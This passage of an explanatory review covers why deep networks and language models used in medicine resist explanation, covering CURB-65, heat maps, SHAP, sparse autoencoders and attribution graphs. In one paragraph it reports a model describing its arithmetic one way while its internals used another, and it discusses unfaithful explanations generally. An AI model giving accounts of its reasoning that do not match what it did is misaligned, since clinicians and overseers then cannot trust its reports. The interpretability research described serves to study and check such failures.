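# Explainability limits of large language models and deep learning in medicine

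## What it means to explain a medical AI's output

Explainability, in medical artificial intelligence, is the degree to which a person can find out why a system gave the output it gave for a particular patient. Most current systems learn their behaviour from data, so there is no written list of steps from a scan or a set of notes to a result that a person could look up. Writers disagree about whether this matters. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 publications that argue for or against requiring explanations from clinical AI, and finds no consensus, no trend towards one, and no agreed definition of explainability. Some of the disagreement is about medicine, and some arises because writers differ on whether "explainable", "interpretable" and "transparent" mean the same thing.

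Early medical AI had a milder form of the problem. Expert systems, the leading approach of the 1970s and 1980s, used rules that programmers wrote with specialists' help. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University to advise on bacterial infections, had several hundred if-then rules, and a doctor could type WHY or HOW to see the rules it had used. William Clancey, who worked on the system, later pointed out that its rule against giving tetracycline to young children did not include the reason (the drug harms growing teeth and bones), so the program could list the rule but not justify it. Writing rules by hand was also slow, and nobody managed to write good rules for recognizing pneumonia on an X-ray. Models that learn from examples took over that kind of work in the 2010s.

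### One patient, three systems

Suppose a 71-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with a cough and a fever, and the doctor suspects pneumonia. She is newly confused and takes 32 breaths a minute, but her blood pressure and blood urea are normal.

CURB-65, a bedside score, can help doctors decide where to treat the patient. *Explainability in Deep Learning in Healthcare and Medicine* (Raghupathi, 2026) gives it as an example of a system "interpretable by design". It assigns one point each for confusion, raised urea, a respiratory rate of 30 or more, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more. The patient scores 3 out of 5 because of her confusion, breathing rate and age, which on the usual thresholds suggests hospital treatment. Anyone can follow how her findings produce the score, and can see that at 28 breaths a minute she would have scored 2. The sum does not show why these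 five items count, or why they count equally. For that, a doctor has to go back to the patient studies behind the score.

Her chest X-ray goes to a deep network, a model consisting of many layers of simple numerical units. For the software, the film is a grid of brightness values. A typical unit takes some of those values, multiplies each by a number (a "weight"), adds up the results, and passes the total on if it is above zero:

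output of a unit = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming values, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. The next layer does the same with the previous layer's outputs, and so on through dozens of layers, until a final unit gives a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.91 for pneumonia.

The weights start out more or less random. During training, a program runs the network on many thousands of films already labeled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". It measures how far each output is from the label and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds, the outputs mostly match the labels. No engineer chose any of the weights, and none of them is labeled with a medical finding such as "fluid in the lung".

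The question "why 0.91?" could be asking which part of the film raised the number, what pattern in that part raised it, which training films made that pattern count, or whether the pattern has anything to do with pneumonia. The score doesn't answer any of these questions, so someone has to investigate them separately. Raghupathi argues that the patterns such networks use have no simple verbal description and can't be reduced to rules that a clinician could inspect.

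A large language model (LLM) is a deep network too, but its developers train it to predict text. They split a very large body of writing into pieces (words or parts of words) and adjust the model's weights until it assigns a high probability to the piece that comes next. Further training on sample answers and people's ratings of answers enables the model to answer questions, summarise and draft. If the doctor pastes in the woman's notes and asks for a diagnosis, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end, and repeats the cycle until the screen shows something like "community-acquired pneumonia; consider sepsis". This randomness is one reason the same input can produce different outputs. *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2025)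 lists this variability among the difficulties that cause older explanation methods to fail.

When a language model gives the diagnosis, a doctor who asks "why pneumonia?" might want to know which phrases in the notes made that word likely, what in the training text tied those phrases to it, or whether a second run would have produced "heart failure" instead. Unlike with the X-ray network, the doctor can also type "why?" and get a fluent reply. But the same procedure generates that reply, and nothing in the procedure forces it to match the computation that led to the diagnosis.

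The open-endedness complicates testing as well as explanation. In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a discussion paper on generative AI, the class of systems, including LLMs, that produce new text or images. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the FDA concedes in the paper that methods developed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit these systems, because the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to sample.

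### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

A *black box* is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose users and makers cannot understand why it produces a given output. The X-ray network and the LLM are both black boxes, but CURB-65 is not. Blackman and Veerapen use a looser definition, which requires only that the patient and the people caring for her cannot understand the system. The difference matters because a system that engineers understand but patients and clinicians do not calls for a different remedy from one that nobody understands.

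One response to a black box is to build an *interpretable model* instead, one simple enough that a person can follow how it reached an output, such as a short points score. The other is to keep the black box and add a *post hoc explanation*, an account of the output that a separate method or the model itself produces afterwards. For images, this is usually a *heat map*, which colours the regions said to have influenced the output. For a patient record, it is often a set of *feature scores*, which give each input variable (age, heart rate, a blood test) a share of the result. For LLMs, it tends to be text, including the *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before or with its answer.

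*Transparency* means disclosing how a system was built, trained and tested. Mesinovic and colleagues treat it as part of explainability, and the two often occur together, but a hospital could know every detail of the X-ray network's training films, and its error rate at each test site, without knowing why this film scored 0.91. Disclosure does help a hospital check for *distribution shift*, a difference between the patients or conditions in testing and those where the system is used. If all the test films came from adults, a children's hospital has reason to doubt, even without a heat map, that the system will work as well on its patients.

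The distinction that causes most trouble in practice is between an explanation that is *faithful*, in that it names the factors that caused the output, and one that is *plausible*, in that it sounds right to a reader. Here is an invented case. Suppose the hospital's portable X-ray machine stamps a small marker in the corner of each film. Staff use the portable machine for patients too ill to walk to the radiology department, and in the training data those patients had pneumonia more often than others. The network's weights have come to respond to the marker. This is a *shortcut*: a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason unrelated to the disease. (Raghupathi mentions pneumonia models that rely on hospital-specific scan markers as a known kind of error.)

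Suppose a network gives a woman's chest X-ray a pneumonia score of 0.91, and the software adds the explanation "Dense shadow in the lower right lung." The radiologist sees the shadow and agrees. An engineer then blanks out the shadow and runs the film again, and the score is 0.90. When she restores the shadow and blanks out a marker in the corner of the film, the score drops to 0.35. The explanation was true of the patient and made medical sense, but the score depended mostly on the marker. A faithful explanation would have named the marker. That would have sounded absurd, but it would have been far more useful because it would have warned the hospital about the next patient who has the marker and no pneumonia.

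Readers can judge an explanation's plausibility by reading it, but checking its faithfulness requires an experiment like the engineer's. A doctor on a shift has neither the tools nor the time to run one.

### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

People call a system opaque for different reasons. Jenna Burrell, a sociologist of technology, distinguished three of them in 2016, and her classification is still the most useful.

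The simplest barrier to explanation is secrecy. A company may refuse to reveal how its product works to protect a trade secret. This problem isn't specific to deep networks, since a vendor could also keep a five-item points score secret and show hospitals only the totals. A contract or law that requires disclosure would solve it.

Lack of technical knowledge is another barrier. Most clinicians and patients cannot read program code, and they may not understand a statistical model that is clear to its designer. Training helps, as does an expert who can explain the code or model in plain language.

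Neither remedy reduces the opacity that comes from complexity. Even if every weight of the X-ray network were published, the engineers who trained it could not explain in terms a person could follow why the film scored 0.91. The difficulty arises from how learned models store and combine information from their training data.

A complete record of a network's calculation is about as transparent as a system can get, but it doesn't explain the output to a person. Blackman and Veerapen accept that, strictly speaking, even the most complex program "can have its inner workings completely described". An ordinary image network, however, performs something like three billion multiplications on one film. Somebody who worked through them by hand at one a second, without sleeping, would need about 95 years. At the end she would have checked that the answer is 0.91, but she would know no more than before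 about whether the lung or the marker produced it.

### Who decides, and what the output is for

How much a missing explanation matters depends partly on whether the output takes effect without a clinician's judgement (*autonomous* use) or a clinician weighs it along with other evidence (*advisory* use). In advisory use, the woman's doctor can respond to an unexplained 0.91 by looking at the film herself, listening to the chest and ordering a blood test. Blackman and Veerapen object that many arguments for mandatory explanation fail to distinguish the two uses, and assume that using an unexplainable tool means letting it make the decision. They find the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but argue that it does not apply to all medical AI that lacks explanations.

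That seems right, though the line is not sharp. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the August discussion paper, describes a range from purely informational outputs, such as a health risk score, to software that prescribes medication or triggers a series of clinical orders. A system can also be nominally advisory but close to autonomous in practice if the clinician accepts its outputs without scrutiny. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence suggests otherwise.

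The other division is by purpose. *Clinical* uses bear directly on diagnosis or treatment, while *administrative* uses support records, messages, billing, scheduling or insurance coverage. Raghupathi classes appointment scheduling and automated documentation as low-stakes uses that need performance checks more than explanations of single outputs. Mesinovic and colleagues likewise start their roadmap for LLMs with documentation and discharge summaries, which they rate as low-risk, and end it with autonomous triage and treatment suggestions, which they rate as very high-risk. Administrative uses are usually ranked lower because their errors affect patients less directly. A system's purpose does not determine whether the system or a person makes the decision, however, since scheduling software may well act alone and a cancer detector may only advise.

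### How widely hospitals and doctors use these systems

The best official count of AI-enabled clinical devices comes from the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA had authorised about 1,450 by June 2026, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. After the FDA updated its list on 4 September, Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counted 1,614 entries, 1,230 of them in radiology. These figures are only a rough guide to how many devices use deep learning. The list goes back to 1995, so it includes devices older than modern deep networks. The FDA also warns in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that the list is not comprehensive, since staff find entries mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms.

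Mesko found no device on the list that uses generative AI. The Congressional Research Service says only that the FDA "does not appear" to have authorised one. It adds that in March 2026 the FDA gave a patient-facing generative AI application from RecovryAI breakthrough designation, which falls short of authorisation.

Yet doctors already use AI heavily for the sort of work that LLMs do. The American Medical Association (AMA) reports in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* that 81% of surveyed physicians used AI in their practices in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. The exact share is uncertain. TechTarget, a trade news site, gives 72% for the same survey, and Becker's Physician Leadership, in *Physicians’ AI use doubles in 3 years*, describes the 81% as "awareness or use", which would be a weaker claim. The outlets also differ on whether 2,051 or 1,692 doctors took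 part. They agree that 39% use AI for summaries of research and standards of care, and 30% for drafting discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes.

In a survey of 2,174 US hospitals, 31.5% had generative AI built into their electronic health records in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* in Becker's Hospital Review.

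The law partly explains why generative AI is so widely used when no generative devices have been authorised. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 21st Century Cures Act excludes two kinds of software from the definition of a medical device: software for the administrative support of a health care facility and software that serves as an electronic patient record. Such software therefore would not appear on the FDA's list.

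## Why deep networks and language models resist explanation

Size is the most obvious obstacle. MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts the findings section of chest X-ray reports, includes a language model with seven billion *parameters* (learned weights and constants). Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* that the images and text of one examination are split into about 3,400 pieces on average, and that the model computes 4,096 numbers for each piece at each of its 32 layers. That makes roughly 440 million intermediate values for one draft report.

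A very large model can still be explainable. Suppose a risk score added up a million items, each worth a fixed number of points. Nobody could read the whole sum, but a program could accurately list the ten items that contributed most to a given patient's score. Deep networks don't allow this, because their inputs aren't each worth a fixed number of points.

### Inputs without a fixed effect

Take a single unit with two inputs, each 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent:

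output = max(0, fever + shadow − 1)

A unit in a network might output 1 when a patient has both a fever and a shadow on the film, and 0 otherwise. Fever then adds nothing if the film is clear and a full point if it shows a shadow. In a patient with both, removing either finding drops the output from 1 to 0, so each seems responsible for the whole point. An explanation method could credit each with half, but that equal split is a convention somebody chose and doesn't correspond to anything in the unit.

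In a real image network, whether a bright patch raises the pneumonia score depends on thousands of other pixels. If the network is built from rectified linear units, which output either zero or a positive number, its score for any one film can be described exactly. Once an engineer knows which units are above zero, the network reduces to a weighted sum of the pixels. But this formula has a weight for every pixel, and it is valid only until some unit switches on or off, which a small change to the image could cause. Even 20 units allow up to 1,048,576 on-off patterns.

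### Concepts that share units

Some units in a deep network stand for one recognisable thing, as a unit might for an enlarged heart or a chest drain, but many respond to several unrelated things, which makes the network harder to explain. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study by the AI company Anthropic of one of its own models, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trace this to *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has units and so cannot give each concept its own unit. *Glyph* (2026) describes the same mixing of unrelated clinical concepts in models of scans, reports and laboratory results.

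The smallest example has two units and three concepts. Treat the two units' outputs as a point on a flat sheet, and give each concept an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two arrows:

fluid = (1, 0)
drain = (−0.5, 0.87)
enlarged heart = (−0.5, −0.87)

When a concept is present, the network adds its arrow to the state. A later layer reads the concept back by multiplying the state by that arrow, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the products. For two arrows of length 1, the result is the cosine of the angle between them, which is −0.5 at 120 degrees.

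| Concepts present | State | Fluid reads | Drain reads | Heart reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Fluid and drain | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout works when only one concept is present. If that concept is fluid, the reading for fluid is 1, and a unit that turns negative numbers into zero removes the false readings for the other two. When two concepts are present at full strength, the reading for each is only 0.5. When all three are, the arrows cancel, and the state is the same as for a patient who has none of them.

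A value of 0.5 in the first unit could mean fluid with a drain, fluid with an enlarged heart, or a faint sign of fluid alone. No label fits the unit, and switching it off would disturb all three concepts at once.

The arrangement causes a network few problems as long as the concepts seldom occur together. Real models also have thousands of units per layer instead of two. A space with that many dimensions has room for far more directions than units, nearly all of them almost at right angles to each other, so the false readings are much smaller than 0.5. Superposition is still a hypothesis. *MedSAE* (2025), a study of a chest X-ray model, warns that both superposition and the related assumption that models store concepts as directions "may not universally hold".

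### Many models fit the same data

Even a complete explanation of one network would show only how that network reaches its predictions, and many different networks usually fit the same training data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event.

Suppose almost every patient with fast breathing in one hospital's records also has low oxygen. Model A predicts deterioration from breathing rate and model B from oxygen level, and each is right for 90 of 100 test patients. When a patient has both signs, both models raise an alarm. The faithful explanation is fast breathing for A's alarm and low oxygen for B's, so the reason the doctor gets depends on which model the vendor chose. When a patient breathes fast but has normal oxygen, the models disagree, and their equal test scores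 give no basis for choosing between them.

Deep networks that perform about equally well on one set of images can perform differently on another. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google reported in 2020 that networks for reading retinal photographs, identical except for the random choices made during training, did about equally well on ordinary test images but diverged on images from a type of camera missing from the training set. Figures in *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) show a similar pattern between two closely related models: MedGemma-4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images, and the same model after further training of 0.1% of its parameters. On films from a Boston hospital, they answered 88.3% and 89.9% of questions correctly, respectively, which would have given a buyer little reason to prefer either. On films from a Spanish hospital, they answered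 59.0% and 82.1% correctly.

Two networks can behave identically and still differ inside. If an engineer swaps two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly what it did before. A layer of 100 units has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ equivalent orderings. What a researcher learns about "unit 37" may therefore no longer apply after the vendor retrains the network.

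### What language models add

Developers build an X-ray network to answer one fixed question, whereas users can give an LLM any request and its answer may run to hundreds of words. A doctor who reads a discharge summary might ask why it mentions a drug or why it leaves out an allergy. The omission is particularly hard to explain because the output contains no word to trace back. Mesinovic and colleagues add that these models adapt to examples and instructions within the prompt, so an explanation of how a model behaved in one conversation may not apply to the next.

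LLMs are also sensitive to wording. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested this with 26,850 questions about chest X-rays and 92,856 rewordings that kept the meaning. A model might answer no to "Is there a pneumothorax?" but yes to the same question about a collapsed lung, which is the same condition. Across nine models, the answer flipped in 3% to 37% of cases. Replacing a word with a synonym caused the fewest flips (6–8%). Changing "Is there X?" to, say, "Is there any sign of X?" caused the most (25–35%). The researchers switched off random sampling, so randomness in the output doesn't explain the flips. They used a language model to check that each rewording kept the meaning, and a second model agreed with it on 91.6% of a sample, so a few of the flips may come from pairs that were not equivalent.

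Consistent answers aren't necessarily well-founded either. On questions about whether a finding was present, the larger MedGemma-27B changed its answer about half as often as MedGemma-4B (9.4% against 18.2%). But when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a plain grey image, the larger model still gave the same answer 85.0% of the time, against 66.4% for the smaller one. Some of its consistency probably came from the question's text rather than the patient's X-ray.

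Random sampling, when enabled, limits what any explanation can achieve. Suppose a model gives "pneumonia" a probability of 60% and "heart failure" 30%, and the software prints "heart failure". An ideal explanation would account for both probabilities, but the software printed the less likely diagnosis because of a random number.

Vendors of the leading commercial models publish little about their training text. If an X-ray network seems to rely on a marker in the corner of the film, its makers can search the training films for that marker. A hospital that suspects an LLM is repeating an outdated guideline, or has memorised a published case that resembles the test case, usually has no training text to search. Vendors can also change a model without changing the product's name. Mesinovic and colleagues list this "version drift" among the problems for regulators. It also hinders explanation,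 because an investigator who wants to rerun a puzzling case from last month may find that the version used then is no longer available.

### Taking an internal state apart

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out what the numbers inside a network represent and how they produce the output. Their commonest tool for superposition is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small extra network that rewrites an internal state as a sum of a few learned directions. If x is the state (4,096 numbers for one piece of text in MAIRA-2), the autoencoder produces an approximation x̂:

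x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The d's are directions of length 1, which researchers call *features*. The f's, which are never negative, give the strength of each feature in this state, and b is a constant. There are more features than units, and training adjusts everything to make this quantity small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real state and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. The coefficient λ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to accuracy.

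The triangle of concepts shows why the penalty is necessary. The state (0.5, 0.87) equals fluid at strength 1 plus a drain at strength 1. Because the three arrows cancel, it also equals fluid at 2, drain at 2 and enlarged heart at 1. Both versions rebuild the state perfectly, but the penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the first. This assumes that few concepts are active at once, which can be wrong. For the patient with all three findings, the autoencoder would report none.

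Many recent autoencoders replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Bouzid and colleagues keep an average of 256 features out of 16,384. The dictionary in *Glyph* has 8,192 features. Its developers note that the standard method can cause *feature splitting*, in which an autoencoder learns many narrow concepts and misses the broad one a clinician would look for. The number of features a concept is split into depends partly on settings the researchers choose.

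The loss contains no medical concepts, so a feature is at first only a numbered direction. A person or another model has to name it from the inputs that activate it most.

### A diagnosis traced inside Claude

An autoencoder can show which concepts are present at one point in a model, but not how one leads to another. *Attribution graphs* are an attempt to show the route. Lindsey and colleagues built them for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They first trained a more readable stand-in for part of the model, with 30 million features in place of its ordinary units. For a given prompt, they then drew a graph whose nodes are the pieces of the prompt, the active features and the possible next words. An arrow between two nodes carries a weight, for which *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026)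 gives the formula:

weight of arrow from s to t = (activation of s) × (influence of s on t)

If a "pregnancy" feature is active at strength 2 and its influence on a "preeclampsia" feature is 0.4, the arrow from the first to the second has a weight of 0.8. The researchers delete the arrows and nodes that contribute little, then group related features by hand. Where the stand-in fails to match the real model, they insert "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the patterns that govern which earlier words feed into each later one, but do not explain them. The finished graph is a hypothesis about Claude, so they test it by suppressing features in the original model and observing what changes.

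In one medical case, the prompt describes a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. Claude had to name the one other symptom a clinician should ask about. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure.

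Features for preeclampsia were active even though the word was not in the prompt. In the graph, pregnancy was the strongest input to those features, followed by blood pressure, while the pain, headache and liver results contributed less. The preeclampsia features increased the activity of features for other symptoms of the condition. A weaker group of features represented an alternative diagnosis, disease of the gallbladder and bile ducts. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of the alternative diagnosis.

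This is a real result because the experiment changed the model's output in a direction that made sense given the graph. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, goes further and treats the case as a sign of something like understanding. It argues that if the model merely parroted medical text, the graph's arrows would run straight from the words of the prompt to "visual disturbances", with no diagnosis in between. That inference is weaker than it looks, because a sensible intermediate step can coexist with a plain word association. In a simpler test, where Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues found both a route through "Texas" and a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin".

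The researchers call the diagnosis "only a single, brief case study" with textbook symptoms, and say it doesn't justify relying on a model's medical answers without a human expert. In another example, Claude suggested asking a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles about chest pain. The features for a blocked heart artery helped to produce that answer, but they received only weak input from the listed symptoms, and the researchers could not tell whether the model was weighing the two candidate diagnoses against each other. They report that the method gives them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that even in those it captures a small fraction of what the model does.

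Each graph also explains only one predicted piece of text. The preeclampsia graph covers the start of a two-word answer, and a 300-word discharge summary would need hundreds of graphs. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can usually understand a graph in broad outline within an hour or two, before any follow-up experiments.

### Words a model is ready to produce

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, offer a cheaper method. This group, also at Anthropic, published the work in July 2026. They ask which words a given internal state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. For each layer they measure how a small change in the state would shift the model's final state, and average the answer over a thousand prompts. The average is a table of numbers, J (for "Jacobian", the mathematical name for such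 a table of effects). Apart from some rescaling, the method is then one line:

word scores = U × J × h

Here h is the state being inspected, and U is the table the model uses to turn final states into word scores. The highest-scoring words form a readable list. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, and they call the part of the internal state it picks out the J-space.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list contained "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with the "ant" component and left the rest of the state unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts like this one, swapping the hidden middle step produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

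The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal states, but it has an outsized effect on this kind of reasoning. In a further test with 90 prompts, the researchers split each hidden concept into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part. The 28% fell to 6% when they also prevented the change from spreading back into the J-space.

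A hospital might want to use this method. If a doctor asked an LLM about a breathless patient, a list that contained "embolism" before the model had written a word would be informative. *J-Space*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, so the method isn't confined to Anthropic.

But the lens has gaps that matter in medicine. It reads out single pieces of text, while many medical terms consist of several, and some findings on a scan have no short name. It lists words without the relations between them, so "penicillin", "allergy" and "mother" would leave open who has the allergy. Much of a model's work also bypasses the J-space. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in a prompt built around a Spanish passage, the model's choice of a famous author in that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued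 the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Anthropic's plain-language summary lists the recall of simple facts among the things that don't depend on the J-space, and a familiar link between a symptom and a disease might be such a fact. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot predict whether a given task will use the J-space.

### The same methods on medical models

Bouzid and colleagues ran the fullest test on a radiology model, MAIRA-2. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and had GPT-4o describe each feature from 50 examples. They then had an LLM use each description to predict which of up to 200 new examples would activate the feature, and scored the predictions from 0 to 1. Only 288 of the 16,384 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, while 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

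The high-scoring features look useful. One tracked the placement or removal of chest tubes (0.96), another a twisted or calcified aorta (0.89), and a third the word "however" before a finding that might need follow-up (0.93). But the researchers gave GPT-4o only text because they doubted its ability to read X-rays, so the labels describe the reports in which a feature is active and don't identify anything on the film. A low score is also ambiguous, since the feature may be meaningless or GPT-4o may have missed its meaning. When the team pushed selected features up or down to see whether MAIRA-2's reports changed accordingly, some reports changed only in the intended respect, while others also changed elsewhere or didn't change at all.

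Results from models that only process images are more encouraging. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) studied general-purpose models that turn scans into lists of numbers for other software to use. At best, ten autoencoder features recovered 87.8% of the performance that the full list gave on later tasks. The researchers call the approach a promising pathway to systems that work with concepts people can name. However, the figure measures performance over many scans, and the result for one patient might depend on what the ten features leave out.

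*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) uses an autoencoder to search medical documents. The system ranks documents by comparing features, so the features that a question and a document share determine the ranking. This is an advantage over most other projects, which use features to explain a model that computes its output without them. It remains uncertain whether each feature's name is right and why the underlying model assigned the feature to that text.

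Sadanandan and Behzadan came closest to finding the cause of particular wrong answers. They collected 158 cases in which rewording a question had flipped MedGemma-4B's answer, and found one feature, number 3818 at layer 17, that tracked how the question was framed. Removing its contribution closed 45% of the gap between the yes and no scores on average, and completely reversed 15% of the flips. Holding the feature fixed during use cut the flip rate by 31% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. The technique is useful and the causal test is sound within its limits, but in the other 85% of cases the feature was at most part of the reason for the flip.

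Other teams use the same tools to look for faults in models. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a collapsed-lung detector trained on X-rays in which every diseased case also shows a chest drain, so the detector may learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. An auditing model then classifies the image patches where each feature is most active as showing either the disease or a spurious cue. *CRAFT* (2026) traces failures in models that combine images and text, and damps the internal components linked to overcommitment so that the model can decline to answer. According to the paper, earlier studies of the internals of such models had not examined clinical failures, and people would have to validate the cut-offs separately for each place of use.

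### Whether a clinician will ever get a reason this way

Optimists can point to rapid improvements in the tools and to work that automates the slowest manual steps. *ADAG* (2026) describes a program that groups features with similar roles in an attribution graph, then uses a language model to describe each group and check the description. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the labelling of features. These methods also don't depend on the model's explanation of itself, which can be wrong. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that Claude described adding 36 and 59 by carrying digits when its internals showed a different method. A partial explanation can also be enough. Doctors leave out nearly everything when they explain a diagnosis, and a hospital that learns its detector responds to chest drains doesn't need to understand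 the other 16,000 features.

Much of the evidence for scepticism comes from the optimists' own reports. Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding is the "massive complexity" behind even simple answers, which apparently only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe faithfully. A clinician must therefore choose between an account short enough to read on a ward, which omits most of the causes, and a complete one that nobody can read. Automating the interpretation doesn't obviously help, since it uses one black box to interpret another. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that when their method finds nothing wrong with a model, this is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because there is a significant chance that they missed a problem.

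Much of the disagreement is about whether the omitted causes matter for a given output, and most experiments so far don't test that. If suppressing the preeclampsia features changes the answer, that shows the features were necessary, but not that they were sufficient. To test sufficiency, a researcher would have to remove everything the explanation leaves out and check that the answer stays the same. An explanation that passed this test for a particular patient would deserve to be called the reason for the output, even if it were short.

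The arrow from pregnancy to preeclampsia shows that the first concept raised the second in Claude. No graph can show whether it did so by the right amount for a woman with these results, so a clinician would also need obstetric evidence.

For now, the optimists have the better argument when the user is a developer or an auditor, who has access to the model's internals, weeks to work and thousands of cases to compare. A doctor with one patient has none of these. To give her a reason for the model's output, someone would first need to train an autoencoder on the exact version of the model in use, have clinicians check the names of its features, and build software that runs the removal tests on her patient's data within minutes. They would have to redo much of this work whenever the vendor updated the model.

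## Heat maps and feature scores for scans and patient records

Software can compute heat maps and feature scores for one patient, usually in seconds or minutes, without anyone first working out what the units inside the network represent. Harvard Catalyst, Harvard University's clinical research centre, reported in 2022 that some practices already used heat maps to check AI readings of chest X-rays.

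### Computing a heat map

The simplest heat map shows how much the model's score S would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. This rate of change is the *gradient*:

importance of pixel i = ∂S/∂xᵢ

A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in a pixel, which can differ from what the pixel contributed. Suppose a pneumonia score rises with the density of a shadow up to a density of 5 and then levels off. If the shadow's density is 8, a slight increase doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and the map leaves the shadow blank, even though the shadow produced the whole score. *Integrated gradients* avoids this problem by starting from an empty image, fading in the real film step by step, and adding up the gradients along the way. *Guided backpropagation* drops negative values as it works backwards through the network, which gives sharper pictures.

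Grad-CAM, the method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, appears in nearly every recent medical study of heat maps. It uses the last layer of the network that still keeps track of position in the image. In DenseNet-121, a common image network, that layer holds 1,024 small grids of numbers, each recording where on the film a learned pattern occurs. The software gives each grid A a weight α, equal to the average gradient of the score across the grid's cells. It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the film:

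map = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + αₖAₖ)

Suppose a heat map combines two grids of four cells each. The first has a weight of 0.5 and contains a 4 in the lower right cell and zeros elsewhere. The second has a weight of −1 and contains a 2 in the upper left and a 1 in the lower right. The lower right cell of the map gets 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1. The upper left gets −2, which becomes 0. The doctor sees one highlighted patch but can't see that the upper left of the film counted against pneumonia.

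### Sharing out a risk score

The usual method for patient records is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. It uses a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings. The software adds a patient's characteristics to the model one at a time, measures how much each one changes the prediction, and averages the changes over every possible order.

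Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of deterioration for a patient with neither factor A nor factor B, 20% with A alone, 16% with B alone and 40% with both. For a patient with both, SHAP divides the extra 30 percentage points between A and B.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 20 − 10 = 10 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| B, then A | 40 − 16 = 24 | 16 − 10 = 6 |
| Average | 17 | 13 |

The scores add up to 30, as they should. But on their own the factors add only 10 and 6 points. The other 14 come from the combination, and SHAP has put 7 into each score without saying so. A different model, in which A always adds 17 points and B always adds 13, would give this patient exactly the same scores. The two models disagree about what happens without A: the second predicts 23%, the first 16%. A doctor who reads "A: 17 points" and subtracts would get the first model wrong by 7 points. (Neither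 figure says what treating A would do for the patient. Both describe only the model.)

With n variables, the score for variable i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T with i) − v(T) ]

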